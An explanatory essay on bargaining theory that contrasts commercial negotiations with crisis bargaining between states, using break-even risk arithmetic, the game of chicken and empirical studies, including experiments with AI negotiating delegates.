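# Why firmness that is acceptable in commercial deals becomes dangerous in crisis bargaining

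## What do firmness, deadlock and stakes mean in a negotiation?

Two parties bargain when both would gain from an agreement but they disagree about its terms. Economists study bargaining over wages, prices and lawsuits. Political scientists study crisis bargaining, in which states negotiate and failure may lead to military force. In both settings, a party that holds out can hope for better terms but risks ending with no agreement. Commercial negotiators take that risk routinely, but between armed states, holding out can help start a war. The comparison now matters in practice to people who build AI systems, because firms let these systems negotiate for them.

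In the first of two invented disputes, a pump maker wants 10,000 valves for next year and is haggling with a supplier over the price. The buyer already holds a quote of $100 per valve from a second supplier. The first supplier could sell the same machine time to another customer, but would earn more from the valves at any price above $80. An agreement here is a signed contract, and a deadlock is a negotiation that ends without one. In a deadlock, the buyer takes the $100 quote, the supplier turns to the other customer, and each has lost perhaps $10,000 in staff time and delay. Those fallbacks are the firms' outside options, meaning the best each can do without this agreement. Both firms do better with almost any price between $80 and $100 than with a deadlock.

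In the second dispute, two states face each other across a strait. Until this year each controlled about half of the traffic. Now each claims more, and both have sent warships. An agreement is any division of patrols and passage that both navies observe. In a deadlock, the talks end and the warships stay. Neither state can get a second strait elsewhere, so its outside option is whatever it can get with its ships, which may mean a long standoff or a fight. Suppose control of the whole strait is worth 100 to each state, each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would cost each 30. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 30 = 20 to each, so both would prefer any division that gives each more than 20.

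In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling set aside the search for mutual gains and looked at situations in which more for one side means less for the other. His examples include the sale of a business to the only interested buyer, and two trucks full of dynamite that meet on a road wide enough for one. Although only the trucks risk an explosion, both cases have a range of outcomes that each side prefers to no agreement. Each side would concede ground within that range if it had to, and the other side knows this, so the logic of the situation does not determine which outcome they will reach.

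### Three parts of firmness

A negotiator's firmness consists of how much it demands, how slowly it concedes, and how difficult it makes its own later concessions. These vary separately and carry different risks, though people tend to speak of them as one trait.

The size of the demand is the easiest part of firmness to observe. *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) pooled 374 effects from 90 studies. Ambitious opening offers brought better terms than moderate ones when the parties reached a deal, but they also led to more deadlocks, which this literature usually calls impasses. The effect on terms was larger than the effect on impasses (1.14 against 0.42 on a standardised scale), though the impasse figure rests on only 13 effects. In two further experiments with 2,121 people, the extra impasses occurred largely because ambitious offers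 angered the recipients.

Pace is a matter of when the concessions come. Suppose the valve buyer opens at $80 and would go to $100 at the very end. If *t* runs from 0 at the start of the talks to 1 at the deadline, a simple model of its offers is

offer(*t*) = 80 + 20 × *t*^*k*

With *k* = 1 the buyer concedes steadily and offers $90 halfway through. At the same point it offers only $81.25 with *k* = 4, and about $96.80 with *k* = 1/4. Researchers call the late conceder "boulware" and the early one a "conceder". Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, consider a single exponent too crude because it cannot describe somebody who holds still, moves quickly and then holds still again. They fit a curve with separate terms for the price around which the offers move, the total distance covered and the speed. In their test case, a house sale in which any price from $225,000 to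 $235,000 suited both parties, human bargainers' offers centred near the midpoint. They made their concessions in short bursts that took up roughly a third of the negotiation.

Commitment is the part that matters most for what follows, and the least intuitive. A commitment is a step that makes it impossible for a party to concede later, or penalizes it for doing so. Schelling imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. Announcing $16,000 as a limit persuades nobody, so the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and forfeits $5,000 if the price goes any higher. Any price above $16,000 would then cost the buyer more than $21,000 for a house worth $20,000, so $16,000 really is the most the buyer will pay. A seller who sees the bet, and who would still gain at $16,000, can take that price or keep the house. Sending an agent whose instructions nobody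 can change in time has the same effect. So does stationing a small body of troops with no way to escape, since everyone can see that it will have to fight.

The tactic can fail when both sides use it. If offers are sent by letter and bind the sender once signed, as in another of Schelling's examples, the buyer's offer of $16,000 and the seller's offer of $19,000 can cross in the post. Neither side can then change its price, so there is no sale, although both wanted one.

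A negotiator can be firm in one of these ways and soft in another. One valve buyer might open at $81 and then add a dollar a day, with nothing to stop it from going higher. Its demand is large, but it has made no commitment. Another might ask for $90, the middle of the range, after its board has forbidden it to pay more and left for the summer. If the supplier's own board has set a floor of $92, the first buyer can still close a deal and the second cannot, even though the second sounds more reasonable.

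Tone is separate from firmness. In *Project Deal* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic had its Claude models trade real belongings on behalf of 69 employees, some of whom asked for aggressive bargaining. Those employees' goods sold for about $6 more, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After adjustment for asking prices, the aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect. Trades of items such as snowboards and ping-pong balls in one office are thin evidence, but they suggest examining a negotiator's demands before its tone.

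### Five meanings of "high stakes"

"Stakes" is even less precise than "firmness". It can mean at least five things, and the two disputes differ on most of them.

| Sense of "stakes" | Valve contract | Strait |
|---|---|---|
| The prize: what a party gains by getting its way instead of the other side's terms | $100,000, if the buyer asks for $85 and the supplier for $95 | 20 for each state, if each wants a 60–40 split in its own favour |
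| The deadlock cost to oneself | About $10,000 in time and delay | 30, if war follows |
| The deadlock cost to the other side | Much the same, or far more if the supplier has no other customer | 30 between equals, more for a weaker navy |
| The harm to outsiders | Hardly any | Merchant crews, importers, neighbouring states |
| Whether the loss can be reversed | The firms can talk again next month | The dead stay dead |

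The table measures deadlock costs from each party's position before the dispute, which separates missed gains from losses. A buyer that could have bought the valves at $95 and ends up paying $100 elsewhere has missed a saving of $50,000, but it never had that money. Each state held half of the strait, worth 50, before the dispute, and a war leaves it with an expected 20, an expected loss of 30.

A person who calls a negotiation high-stakes may mean any of the five, and they affect how firm a negotiator should be in different ways. A bigger prize is a reason to hold out, and so is a bigger deadlock cost to the other side, which then has more cause to give way. A bigger deadlock cost to oneself is a reason to settle. Both sides may ignore harm to outsiders unless somebody raises it. Irreversibility means that a negotiator whose bluff fails can't use the ordinary remedy of going back to the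 table. The five also don't always rise together. A billion-dollar order can carry an enormous prize and almost no deadlock cost if a second supplier is just as good, while a standoff over an uninhabited rock can carry a small prize and an enormous deadlock cost. From here on, "stakes" by itself means the deadlock cost.

Raising the cost of deadlock has no simple effect, as the strait example shows. If the cost of war to each state rises from 30 to 45, fighting is worth only 5 to each. The divisions that both states prefer to war used to run from 20–80 to 80–20, and now run from 5–95 to 95–5. The wider range should make agreement easier, but the added settlements are lopsided, and a state that accepts anything better than war can now end up with 6.

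### Why a deal that suits both sides can fail

Game theorists analyse such situations by looking for an equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no side can do better by changing only its own choice. If the valve buyer will pay $85 and no more, and the supplier will take $85 and no less, neither can get a better result by changing its position alone. The same is true at $95, so the dispute has many equilibria, and the definition does not determine which one will occur. It also does not determine which side will yield in the game of chicken, where each side wants the other to yield and both do worst if neither does.

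Rational parties can miss every acceptable deal even when many exist. The political scientist James Fearon made this the central puzzle about war. Both sides lose something by fighting, so there should be a settlement beforehand that both would prefer. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) finds two convincing reasons why rational states may still miss it. First, each side knows more about its own strength and resolve than the other does, and has a reason to misstate them. The valve supplier cannot learn the buyer's true fallback by asking, because a buyer with a $100 quote would like the supplier to believe that it is $88. Second, a deal may require a promise that one side will later want to break. A state that gives up its patrols this year may face larger demands next year from a neighbour that the concession has strengthened, and no court will enforce the original terms.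 Fearon also considers issues that cannot be divided, such as which prince sits on a throne, but finds this explanation less persuasive because states can usually add side-payments or link the issue to others.

Fearon uses "deadlock" for a situation in which no agreement exists that both sides prefer to war, and argues that it is wrong to assume rational states can face one. In the valve and strait examples, the word means any negotiation that ends without agreement, even if twenty good deals were available.

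Private information also explains why a negotiator can deliberately accept some risk of failure. Powell (2006) describes this as a trade-off between risk and return. The more a state offers, the more likely the other is to accept and the less likely war becomes, but the worse the terms are for the state making the offer. A negotiator who does not know the other side's limit and never risks a refusal is probably conceding too much. This reasoning is sensible in a commercial deal. Whether it also applies in a military crisis depends on how large a risk the state accepts and what it loses if the gamble fails.

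### The AI delegate and the question

A principal is the person, firm or state that a negotiator represents. An AI delegate is an AI system that negotiates for a principal and makes or accepts offers without asking for approval at each step. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from an Advisor, which proposes moves that a person may reject, and a Coach, which comments on moves that a person has drafted. In the paper's experiment, 243 people traded chips in groups of three. More of them preferred the Advisor (44%) than the Delegate (19%), but only access to the Delegate significantly raised the groups' total gains. With the other two, people edited or ignored the AI's proposals, usually for the worse. But a person who reviews each move could also catch a demand that goes too far. With a delegate, the instructions or the system itself must provide that check.

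Delegates of this kind already handle disputes much like the one over valves. Walmart uses them for small contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026). Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations over quantity and payment between AI buyers and AI sellers, and the agents reached agreement in 98.9% of them. But in 19.2% of cases, the weakest group of models accepted a contract that lost money for one party, which would have been better off with a deadlock.

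A human negotiator's patience depends more or less on how much they would lose from delay. A principal can prompt an AI delegate to act with any level of patience, whatever the principal would actually lose from delay. Among the factors that Liang and Xu's experiment varied, the patience stated in the prompt accounted for 90% of the variation in how the two sides divided the gains, so whoever writes the prompt chooses at least one part of the delegate's firmness.

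A delegate can be loyal to its principal and still misjudge how firm to be. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) separates the "vertical" problem of making an AI system do what its principal wants from the "horizontal" problem of dealings between several principals, which includes bargaining. Two delegates can each faithfully follow their state's instructions to hold out, and leave both states at war over a strait they could have shared.

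An AI delegate has a reason to grow less firm as the deadlock cost rises, because each added chance of deadlock then does the principal more harm. But an opponent who knows the delegate will soften has a reason to make deadlock look worse, or to actually make it worse. Research on human bargainers supports softening less than one might expect. Hüffmeier, Freund and colleagues (2014), in *Being tough or being nice?*, combined 34 studies and found that hard bargaining earned more on average. They had predicted that soft bargaining would do better where the risk and cost of an impasse were high, but it did not. None of those studies can have put a war at risk, so the result applies more to expensive deadlocks than to disastrous ones. The answer may also differ from one part of firmness to another. A delegate could keep its demand and concede sooner, or it could keep both its demand and its pace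 of concession and only refuse to bind itself.

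## Why can a commercial negotiator usually afford to hold firm?

A negotiator who already has an acceptable offer can take it or hold out for a better one. Suppose the offer is worth *s*, measured from the negotiator's position before the dispute. If holding out works, the negotiator gains an extra *g*, for a total of *s* + *g*. If it ends in deadlock, the negotiator loses *L*. Holding out adds *p* to the chance of deadlock.

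Settling yields *s* for certain. Holding out yields *s* + *g* with probability 1 − *p*, and −*L* with probability *p*, so on average it is worth

(1 − *p*)(*s* + *g*) − *pL* = (*s* + *g*) − *p*(*s* + *g* + *L*)

Holding out pays when this is more than *s*, which means that *g* must be greater than *p*(*s* + *g* + *L*). Dividing by the bracket gives

*p* < *g* / (*s* + *g* + *L*)

The fraction on the right is the break-even risk. Holding out is worth more than settling only if the added chance of deadlock is below it. The numerator is what the negotiator can gain by holding out, and the denominator is the difference between the best outcome, *s* + *g*, and the worst, −*L*.

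Suppose a settlement is worth *s* = 20 and holding firm could add *g* = 5. If a deadlock leaves the negotiator with nothing, the break-even risk is 5/25, or 20%. A negotiator who loses the deal one time in five and gets 25 the other four times averages 20, the same as by settling every time. If a deadlock instead brings a loss of 10,000, the break-even risk falls to 5/10,025, which is about 0.05%, or one chance in 2,000. The possible gain is the same, but the negotiator can now accept only about a four-hundredth of the risk.

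A limit this low is hard to stay under, because negotiators rarely have any basis for telling a risk of 0.05% from one of 1%. Misjudging the risk does little harm when *L* is zero. A negotiator who holds out at a risk of 30%, believing it to be under 20%, gets 17.5 on average instead of 20. But when *L* is 10,000, a negotiator who mistakes a 1% risk for a negligible one gets about −75 on average.

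A bigger deal does not by itself lower the break-even risk. If *s* and *g* both grow a thousandfold while *L* stays at zero, the break-even risk is still 20%. In the valve dispute, suppose the supplier offers $95 to the pump maker, which holds a rival quote of $100. The pump maker can save $50,000 by accepting, could save another $50,000 by getting the price down to $90, and would lose about $10,000 in a deadlock. Its break-even risk is 50/110, or about 45%.

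By the same arithmetic, a government in the strait dispute can justify a large risk of war if it expects to lose fairly little in one. A state that could keep its half (*s* = 0), holds out for 60% (*g* = 10) and expects to lose 30 in a war has a break-even risk of 10/40, or 25%. The break-even risk becomes tiny only when the loss from deadlock is many times the possible gain, and it is no safeguard if the government has underestimated that loss.

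The formula treats settling as certain, although an offer can fall through. It also treats a loss of 10,000 as ten thousand times as bad as a loss of 1, so a party that such a loss would ruin should stop well short of the calculated limit.

### What keeps the deadlock cost low in trade

Most commercial negotiators can make a deal with someone else, as both firms in the valve dispute can. Either firm can also walk away, since no law obliges the pump maker to buy these valves and the supplier cannot use armed force to make it buy them. Courts also protect what each firm already owns, because they enforce property rights and earlier contracts whether or not the two agree on next year's price. Neither state in the strait can count on a court to protect the half it already controls.

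A deadlock can ruin a firm, for example if its only customer goes elsewhere, but the law limits even that loss. Shareholders in a limited company can lose their investment, but they keep their houses. In the United States, a company can keep trading under Chapter 11 bankruptcy while a court supervises a settlement with its creditors. Employees and small suppliers may fare worse. Still, people can start another business after a bankruptcy, while a state that has lost a war has no comparable legal procedure.

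Repetition also makes it safer to hold firm. Suppose a purchasing department faces the same choice in 100 contracts, with *s* = 20, *g* = 5, *L* = 0 and a 10% chance of deadlock in each. Settling every time brings in 2,000. Holding out every time brings in 2,250 on average, and the department does worse than 2,000 only if more than 20 negotiations fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of that is less than one in a thousand. Averaging doesn't protect a negotiator who has only one contract, or one whose series of negotiations could be ended by a single deadlock.

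### How often commercial bargaining fails

Laboratory experiments are a poor guide to how often real deals fail. Mertes, Kunz and Hüffmeier (2023), in *A Deep Dive Into Distributive Concession Making and the Likelihood of Impasses*, warn that some earlier designs may have produced extra deadlocks by leaving a very narrow range of acceptable prices. Others may have reduced deadlocks by rewarding participants for agreeing.

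In *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, Larsen (2020) studied records of about 265,000 attempts to sell used cars to dealers at six American auction houses between 2007 and 2010. The seller sets a secret minimum price before the auction. If the highest bid falls short, the auction house phones the seller, who can accept the bid, give up or ask for more. If the seller asks for more, the auction house relays offers between the two sides until one accepts or quits. About 35% of these negotiations ended without a sale.

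Some of the failures were sensible because the seller valued the car more than the buyer did. To identify these, Larsen estimated buyers' values from their bidding and put bounds on sellers' values from their replies to the auction price. In 17–24% of all negotiations, the two sides failed to trade even though the buyer valued the car more than the seller did. The bargaining lost 12–23% of the available gains. Neither side knew the other's limit, but that explains little of the loss. With the same private information, an ideal procedure would have lost only about $9–59 per car, while the actual bargaining lost hundreds of dollars.

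Larsen's counts for cars sold by dealers also show how often firm sellers lost the sale. In 19,583 cases, the seller answered the auction price by asking for more. About two-thirds of the buyers then quit at once, and only 23% of these negotiations ended in a sale. Sellers who got a deal received about $380 more than the auction price on average. If every seller faced those odds, then by the break-even formula, asking for more would be worthwhile only for sellers who stood to gain less than about $110 by accepting the bid. Many of them may well have been in that position, since a seller who is nearly indifferent to an offer loses almost nothing if the buyer quits.

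Haggling over consumer goods also often fails or drags on. *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2018) examined 88 million eBay listings whose sellers had invited offers. Buyers and sellers bargained over more than 25 million of them. A third of these exchanges ended in immediate agreement, and most of the rest ended in a later agreement or none. According to NBER's *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining*, eBay gives each side 48 hours to accept, reject or counter an offer, for up to three rounds each.

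Traders tolerate failure on this scale because they lose little each time. A dealer who doesn't sell a car still has it and can run it through another auction.

### Whether toughness pays

In such conditions, tough bargainers tend to do well. Hüffmeier and colleagues found that hard bargaining led to better economic results, based on 135 measurements. Soft bargaining did better on the 30 measurements of social and emotional results, which matter more if the parties expect to meet again.

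Even the wording of a message can change the price. HKUST (2022), a university in Hong Kong, describes a field experiment in which researchers posed as iPhone buyers on Craigslist, a classified-advertising site, and won larger discounts with tough, firm messages than with warm ones. In a laboratory follow-up, pairs haggled over an antique sugar bowl, and warm buyers paid 15% more on average. A Craigslist buyer who offends one seller can write to the next, so buyers in the field experiment had little to lose from a deadlock. Tone seems to have mattered more in these experiments than in Anthropic's office market, where aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale either.

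AI agents that bargain over prices face the same trade-off between better terms and more failures. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) invited 253 people to write instructions for AI negotiators, and ran about 120,000 negotiations between these agents over the sale of a chair, a tenancy and a job. They rated how strongly each set of instructions emphasised warmth and dominance. Agents with warmer instructions reached agreement more often but got worse terms when they did. Agents with more dominant instructions got better terms in the deals they made, with no significant difference in how often they reached agreement.

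The two qualities can go together. The agent with the best combined results had instructions to prepare at length before talking, which included setting the price at which it would walk away. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and claimed more value than about 93% of its competitors. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now well outdated model, so the pattern is more informative than the exact figures.

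Other trials show that a bargainer can be rejected often and still do well when rejection carries no penalty. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, published by Google DeepMind in March 2026, compared 216 people, several leading language models and statistical programs built for the task in the same trading games. The statistical programs earned the most, even though the other players often rejected their aggressive proposals. The language models proposed more cautiously and did about as well as the people.

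Aggression is less profitable when everybody tries it. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested ten recent models in auctions with three buyers and three sellers. Each buyer submitted one final bid and each seller one final asking price. The auction paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and a pair traded only if the bid was at least as high as the asking price.

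When the agents knew only how the other participants ranked, Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 94.6% of the possible gains and Grok 4.7 agents 97.4%. When Erdogan and colleagues also told them everyone's exact values and costs, the figures fell to 64.1% and 62.1%. Each agent could now see how much there was to gain and demanded more of it, so buyers and sellers who could have traded at a profit failed to agree on a price. The extra information did help some models in other games. In these markets, the agents missed more than a third of the possible gains, but none of them ended up poorer than it began.

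Slow bargaining can reduce the gains from a deal even when it succeeds. The AI buyers and sellers in Liang and Xu's supply negotiations nearly always agreed, but they took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25. Under the experiment's assumptions about the cost of waiting, this delay eliminated 21–34% of the possible gains. A firm that wants its delegate to hold out should consider this loss as well as the risk of losing the deal.

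### Do people refuse less when refusal costs more?

A negotiator can use the break-even formula to decide what to do, but people also turn down offers because they find them insulting. Economists study this with the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money. The other, the responder, can accept or refuse, and if they refuse, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount. In practice, responders often refuse offers below 20% of the total.

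For years, experiments found that raising the sum at stake made little difference to whether people rejected low offers. Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, suspected that the sums had been too small and that too few proposers had made low offers. They ran the game in villages in northeast India, where their budget went much further, and worded the instructions to encourage low offers. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), who later repeated the design with AI models as proposers in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, report that the Indian experiment had 916 participants and four sums, from 20 to 20,000 rupees, or roughly 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local wages. A responder who turned down a fifth of the sum gave up about 20 minutes' pay at the smallest stake and 320 hours' pay at the largest.

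Andersen and colleagues found that responders refused less often when refusal cost them more. For offers of the same proportion, the rejection rate fell towards zero as the sums grew. Proposers offered a smaller share of the larger sums, but still more money.

According to *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), a short outline of the experiment, responders turned down only one of 24 offers at the highest sum, but more than a quarter at the second-highest, which was worth about a month's income. With only 24 offers, the true refusal rate at the highest sum could be as high as about 20%. Polachek and colleagues cite other researchers' warning that the sample was too small to show whether the pattern holds for people in general.

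*Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*, an experiment in Indonesia, supports half of the result. The sum reached three times what an average participant spent in a month. As the stakes rose, responders again became more willing to accept a given percentage, but proposers hardly changed their offers. It therefore seems fairly safe to conclude that people are more willing to accept unfair offers when refusing is expensive, but there is less evidence that the other side will take advantage of this.

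In both experiments, however, the deadlock cost is a forgone gain. A responder who refuses a fifth of 20,000 rupees gives up a great deal of money but loses nothing they already had. The experimenters raised *s* and left *L* at zero. The game also ended with the responder's answer, so refusing could not bring a better offer. The responders' choices therefore show how much people will pay to punish an unfair offer, not how much risk they will take for better terms. No experimenter could ethically test what the same villagers would do if they risked losing their homes by refusing.

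### Commercial disputes with a high deadlock cost

A hospital and a nurses' union can haggle over a pay rise much as the pump maker haggles over valves. If the talks fail and the nurses strike, the hospital loses revenue and the nurses lose wages, but both can recover. Patients, however, may die because their treatment is delayed. The break-even formula leaves out this harm if each negotiator counts only its own loss. With *s* = 20, *g* = 5 and a loss to the hospital of 5, the hospital's limit is 5/30, or about 17%. If the hospital also counts harm to patients equivalent to 1,000, its limit falls to about 0.5%. American law reduces the harm by requiring a union to give a hospital ten days' notice of a strike, which leaves time to move patients and arrange cover.

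Disputes over gas supply can be as dangerous. In January 2009, while the Russian company Gazprom and the Ukrainian company Naftogaz were arguing over prices and debts, Russian gas stopped flowing through Ukraine to the rest of Europe for about two weeks. Households in Bulgaria and other countries lost their heating because their countries, which had no part in the dispute, could not quickly get gas from elsewhere. Both companies were wholly or mainly state-owned, but they were arguing over the kind of terms that any supplier and customer negotiate.

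Diplomats often negotiate over things nobody will fight about. If two governments cannot agree on extra flights between their capitals, they keep the old timetable, so either can hold out for better terms about as comfortably as the pump maker.

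## What happens in a game of chicken when neither side adjusts to the cost of a crash?

The break-even formula assumes that the negotiator can estimate the added chance of deadlock. In a standoff, that chance depends on whether the other side also holds out, and the other side is making the same calculation. The simplest model of this problem is the game of chicken, named after a contest in which two people drive towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. *Cooperation in Intergroup, N-Person and Two-Person Games of Chicken* proposes a version between teams as a model of both military conflicts and industrial disputes, since a war or a strike can follow when neither side yields.

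Each side chooses to hold or to yield without seeing the other's choice. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

| | B yields | B holds |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **A holds** | +1, −1 | −*C*, −*C* |

*C* is the deadlock cost, measured in units of what a side gains by winning. It is greater than 1, so a crash is worse than yielding to a side that holds. The strait dispute fits the table. If both states yield, each keeps its half. If only one holds, it gets 60% of the strait, so it gains 10 and the other loses 10. If both hold, each loses 30 in a war. Dividing these payoffs by 10 gives *C* = 3.

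If *C* were below 1, the same table would be a prisoner's dilemma, which people often confuse with chicken, and each side would do better to hold no matter what the other did. In chicken, a side that expects the other to hold does better to yield. This fits the observation in *A Model of Human Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2013) that people cooperate more in repeated chicken than in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with similar payoffs.

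### Three equilibria

If B will yield, A gets +1 by holding and 0 by yielding, so A should hold. If B will hold, A gets −*C* by holding and −1 by yielding, so A should yield. The game therefore has two equilibria in which one side holds and the other yields. Both yielding is not an equilibrium, because either side could gain by holding instead.

In the third equilibrium, each side chooses at random. Suppose B holds with probability *q*. A's average payoffs are then

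yielding: −*q*

holding: (1 − *q*) − *qC*

A's expected payoffs from holding and yielding are equal when *qC* = 1, so *q* = 1/*C*. If B holds less often, A should always hold, and if B holds more often, A should always yield. The same reasoning applies to B, so in this "mixed" equilibrium each side holds with probability 1/*C*, and they crash with probability 1/*C*². In the strait, each state would hold one time in three and war would follow one time in nine.

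A bigger prize makes both sides firmer. If each state wants 70% of the strait instead of 60%, winning is worth 20, *C* falls to 1.5, and the chance of war rises from 11% to 44%. *Emergence of Cooperation in the thermodynamic limit* (2018) uses methods from the physics of magnets to analyse an unlimited population of players, and also concludes that more players fight when the prize grows and the cost of injury does not.

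### Fixed and adjusting firmness

Suppose that *C* rises from 2 to 100. The outcome depends on whether the two sides change how often they hold.

| Situation | Each side holds | Games that end in a crash | Average crash loss to each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C* = 2, mixed equilibrium | 50% | 25% | 0.5 |
| *C* = 100, mixed equilibrium | 1% | 0.01% | 0.01 |
| *C* = 100, both keep the 50% habit | 50% | 25% | 25 |

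A crash is fifty times as bad in the last two rows as in the first. The sides' average loss from crashes falls to a fiftieth of what it was if they adjust to this, but grows fiftyfold if they don't. The danger in this game therefore comes from firmness that does not respond to the cost. A large deadlock cost does not by itself make crashes frequent, although in some other models costlier conflict does become more likely.

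If each side only partly adjusts to the higher cost of a crash, the average loss may still rise. When each holds in 10% of games instead of 50%, they crash in only 1% of games, but the average loss is 1, twice what it was at *C* = 2. To prevent any increase, each would have to hold in no more than about 7% of games.

A side might be tempted not to adjust because it can gain if the other side does. Suppose only A keeps standing firm 50% of the time at *C* = 100, and B knows it. B's best reply is to yield every time. The two never crash, and A gains 0.5 per game on average at B's expense. A loses heavily only if B also stands firm that often.

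### Why would real players find the mixed equilibrium?

In the mixed equilibrium, neither side has a reason to hold exactly 1% of the time. When B holds with probability 1/*C*, A gets the same average payoff from holding, yielding or any mixture of the two. A's 1% chance of holding matters only because it makes B indifferent too.

When the crash costs differ, the mixed equilibrium has the side with more to lose holding firm more often. Suppose a crash would cost A 100 and B only 2. B must hold 1% of the time to keep A indifferent between holding and yielding, and A must hold 50% of the time to keep B indifferent. A therefore holds fifty times as often as B. Two governments would probably not behave like this, so the mixed equilibrium is a doubtful prediction for any particular pair of states.

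The mixed equilibrium makes more sense for a large population whose members keep meeting one another. If fewer than 1/*C* of them hold, holding earns more than yielding and more people take it up, while if more than 1/*C* hold, yielding earns more. Nobody has to randomise, since some people can always hold while others always yield. Biologists call a behaviour evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative can spread once the population has adopted it. *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (2015) notes that only the mixed equilibrium, of chicken's three, is evolutionarily stable.

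*Separating the Hawks from the Doves* (Oprea, Henwood and Friedman, 2011) tested this prediction with students at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Its payoffs, once rescaled, match the table above with *C* = 1.5, so in the mixed equilibrium two-thirds of the players should hold. There were eight sessions, each with ten or twelve students. In two-minute rounds, the students could switch between holding and yielding at any time and saw their earnings change immediately.

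In half of the rounds, every student played against all the others. The share who held firm reached two-thirds within seconds and stayed close to it. Many students stuck mainly to one choice rather than each holding firm about two-thirds of the time. The group earned only about 55% of what it could have earned without crashes.

In the other rounds, Oprea and colleagues divided the same students into two groups, and each student played only against members of the other group. Nobody told the students which arrangement was in force. One group drifted towards holding and the other towards yielding. By the end of a round, the share of students who held differed between the groups by about 60 percentage points, compared with 23 when everyone played everyone. Earnings rose to 77% of the maximum but became much less equal. The groups did not diverge immediately. In later rounds, holding first jumped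 in both groups and then subsided, which the researchers suggest may reflect short-lived vendettas.

The two-group rounds resemble a standoff between two states more closely, since each state meets the same opponent and never plays against itself. They suggest that, with enough practice, one side comes to yield. But these students learned by crashing repeatedly at the cost of a few cents. At *C* = 100, players learn poorly from experience. Against an opponent who holds 1% of the time, a player who always holds will win 99 games on average before the first crash, and until then will have seen only evidence that holding is safe.

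*Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* proposes a different solution for two players who know they are in identical positions and will therefore reach the same decision. They need only compare the outcomes in which both do the same thing, and with the payoffs used here, both should yield. The argument fails if either player can decide separately, because the best reply to someone who is certain to yield is to hold.

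### Do people yield more when a crash is worse?

Few experiments have varied the crash payoff in chicken, and their results are mixed. In 1960, Minas, Scodel, Marlowe and Rawson had people play two versions that differed only in how bad the crash was. The version with the worse crash produced fewer crashes and more games in which one player held firm and the other yielded. Rapoport and Chammah later used five versions with crash payoffs from −3 to −40, but accounts of their result conflict.

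A more recent experiment found no response to the crash payoff. In *Beyond Hawks and Doves*, Bigoni, Blazquez De Paz and Le Coq (2024) gave players eleven options, from the most aggressive to the most accommodating. If both players chose the most aggressive option, each earned 5 points in one version and 15 in another. A player who gave way completely to an aggressive opponent earned 24. Behaviour and total earnings did not differ between the versions. But the change from 5 to 15 was modest, and it reduced the number of equilibria in which neither player randomises from six to two, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of a worse crash.

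Whether people count a crash as a loss may matter as much as how bad it is. Kuper-Smith and Korn (2025), in *Loss avoidance during social interactions*, asked 603 people in Britain to each make one choice in a game of chicken. The versions of the game differed only by a constant added to or subtracted from every payoff, so the differences between outcomes and all three equilibria stayed the same. When the crash was the only outcome below zero, 91% of people yielded. When every outcome except winning was below zero, only 49% did. In the other versions, 76% yielded.

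This evidence suggests that two people facing the same crash may differ in firmness because they start from different reference points. A government that finds its present share of the strait acceptable sees war as the loss to avoid, while one that believes it has already been robbed may see winning as the only way to avoid a loss, and so hold firm more often. The choices in this experiment were hypothetical, although Sermat found in 1967 that people playing chicken for real money cooperated about as much as people playing for points.

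Firmness can also change for reasons unrelated to payoffs. *Prolonged exertion of self-control causes increased sleep-like frontal brain activity* describes an experiment with a similar game, in which 86% of one group made the peaceful choice, compared with 41% of a group that had just spent a long time exercising self-control. Ministers in the second week of a crisis may be in a similar state.

### What if each side expects the other to yield?

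In each of the two equilibria where neither side randomises, both sides correctly expect the same side to yield. If A expects B to yield and B expects A to yield, each holds firm, which is the right choice given its belief, and they crash.

A high crash cost gives some protection against this mistake. At *C* = 2, a side should hold if it thinks the other is more likely than not to yield, so mild overconfidence on both sides is enough to cause a crash. At *C* = 100, a side should hold only if it is more than 99% sure the other will yield. Two governments that are each 90% sure will therefore both back down, but they will go to war if each is 99.5% sure, and a government may well express that much confidence after a rival has backed down several times.

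Even young children learn to predict an opponent, though not immediately. In *Learning to adaptively cooperate through social interactions during childhood and adolescence* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), children played chicken against two kinds of opponent controlled by the experimenters. They learned to swerve more often against opponents who usually went straight than against those who usually swerved. Preschoolers showed a significant difference only after 20 rounds with simplified payoffs that included no losses. Older children and adolescents also treated the two opponents alike in the first of five blocks of rounds. In a crisis, war may begin before a state has had the several rounds it needs to learn how firm its opponent is.

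### Conventions, mediators and moving in turn

Two sides can avoid this mistake if they can use something outside the payoffs to determine who should yield. Drivers at an unmarked crossroads play a kind of chicken, and in many countries the one on the left yields to the one on the right. Once both know the rule, neither gains by breaking it, because the driver on the left would crash and the driver on the right would give up priority for nothing. The rule works equally well for any *C* above 1.

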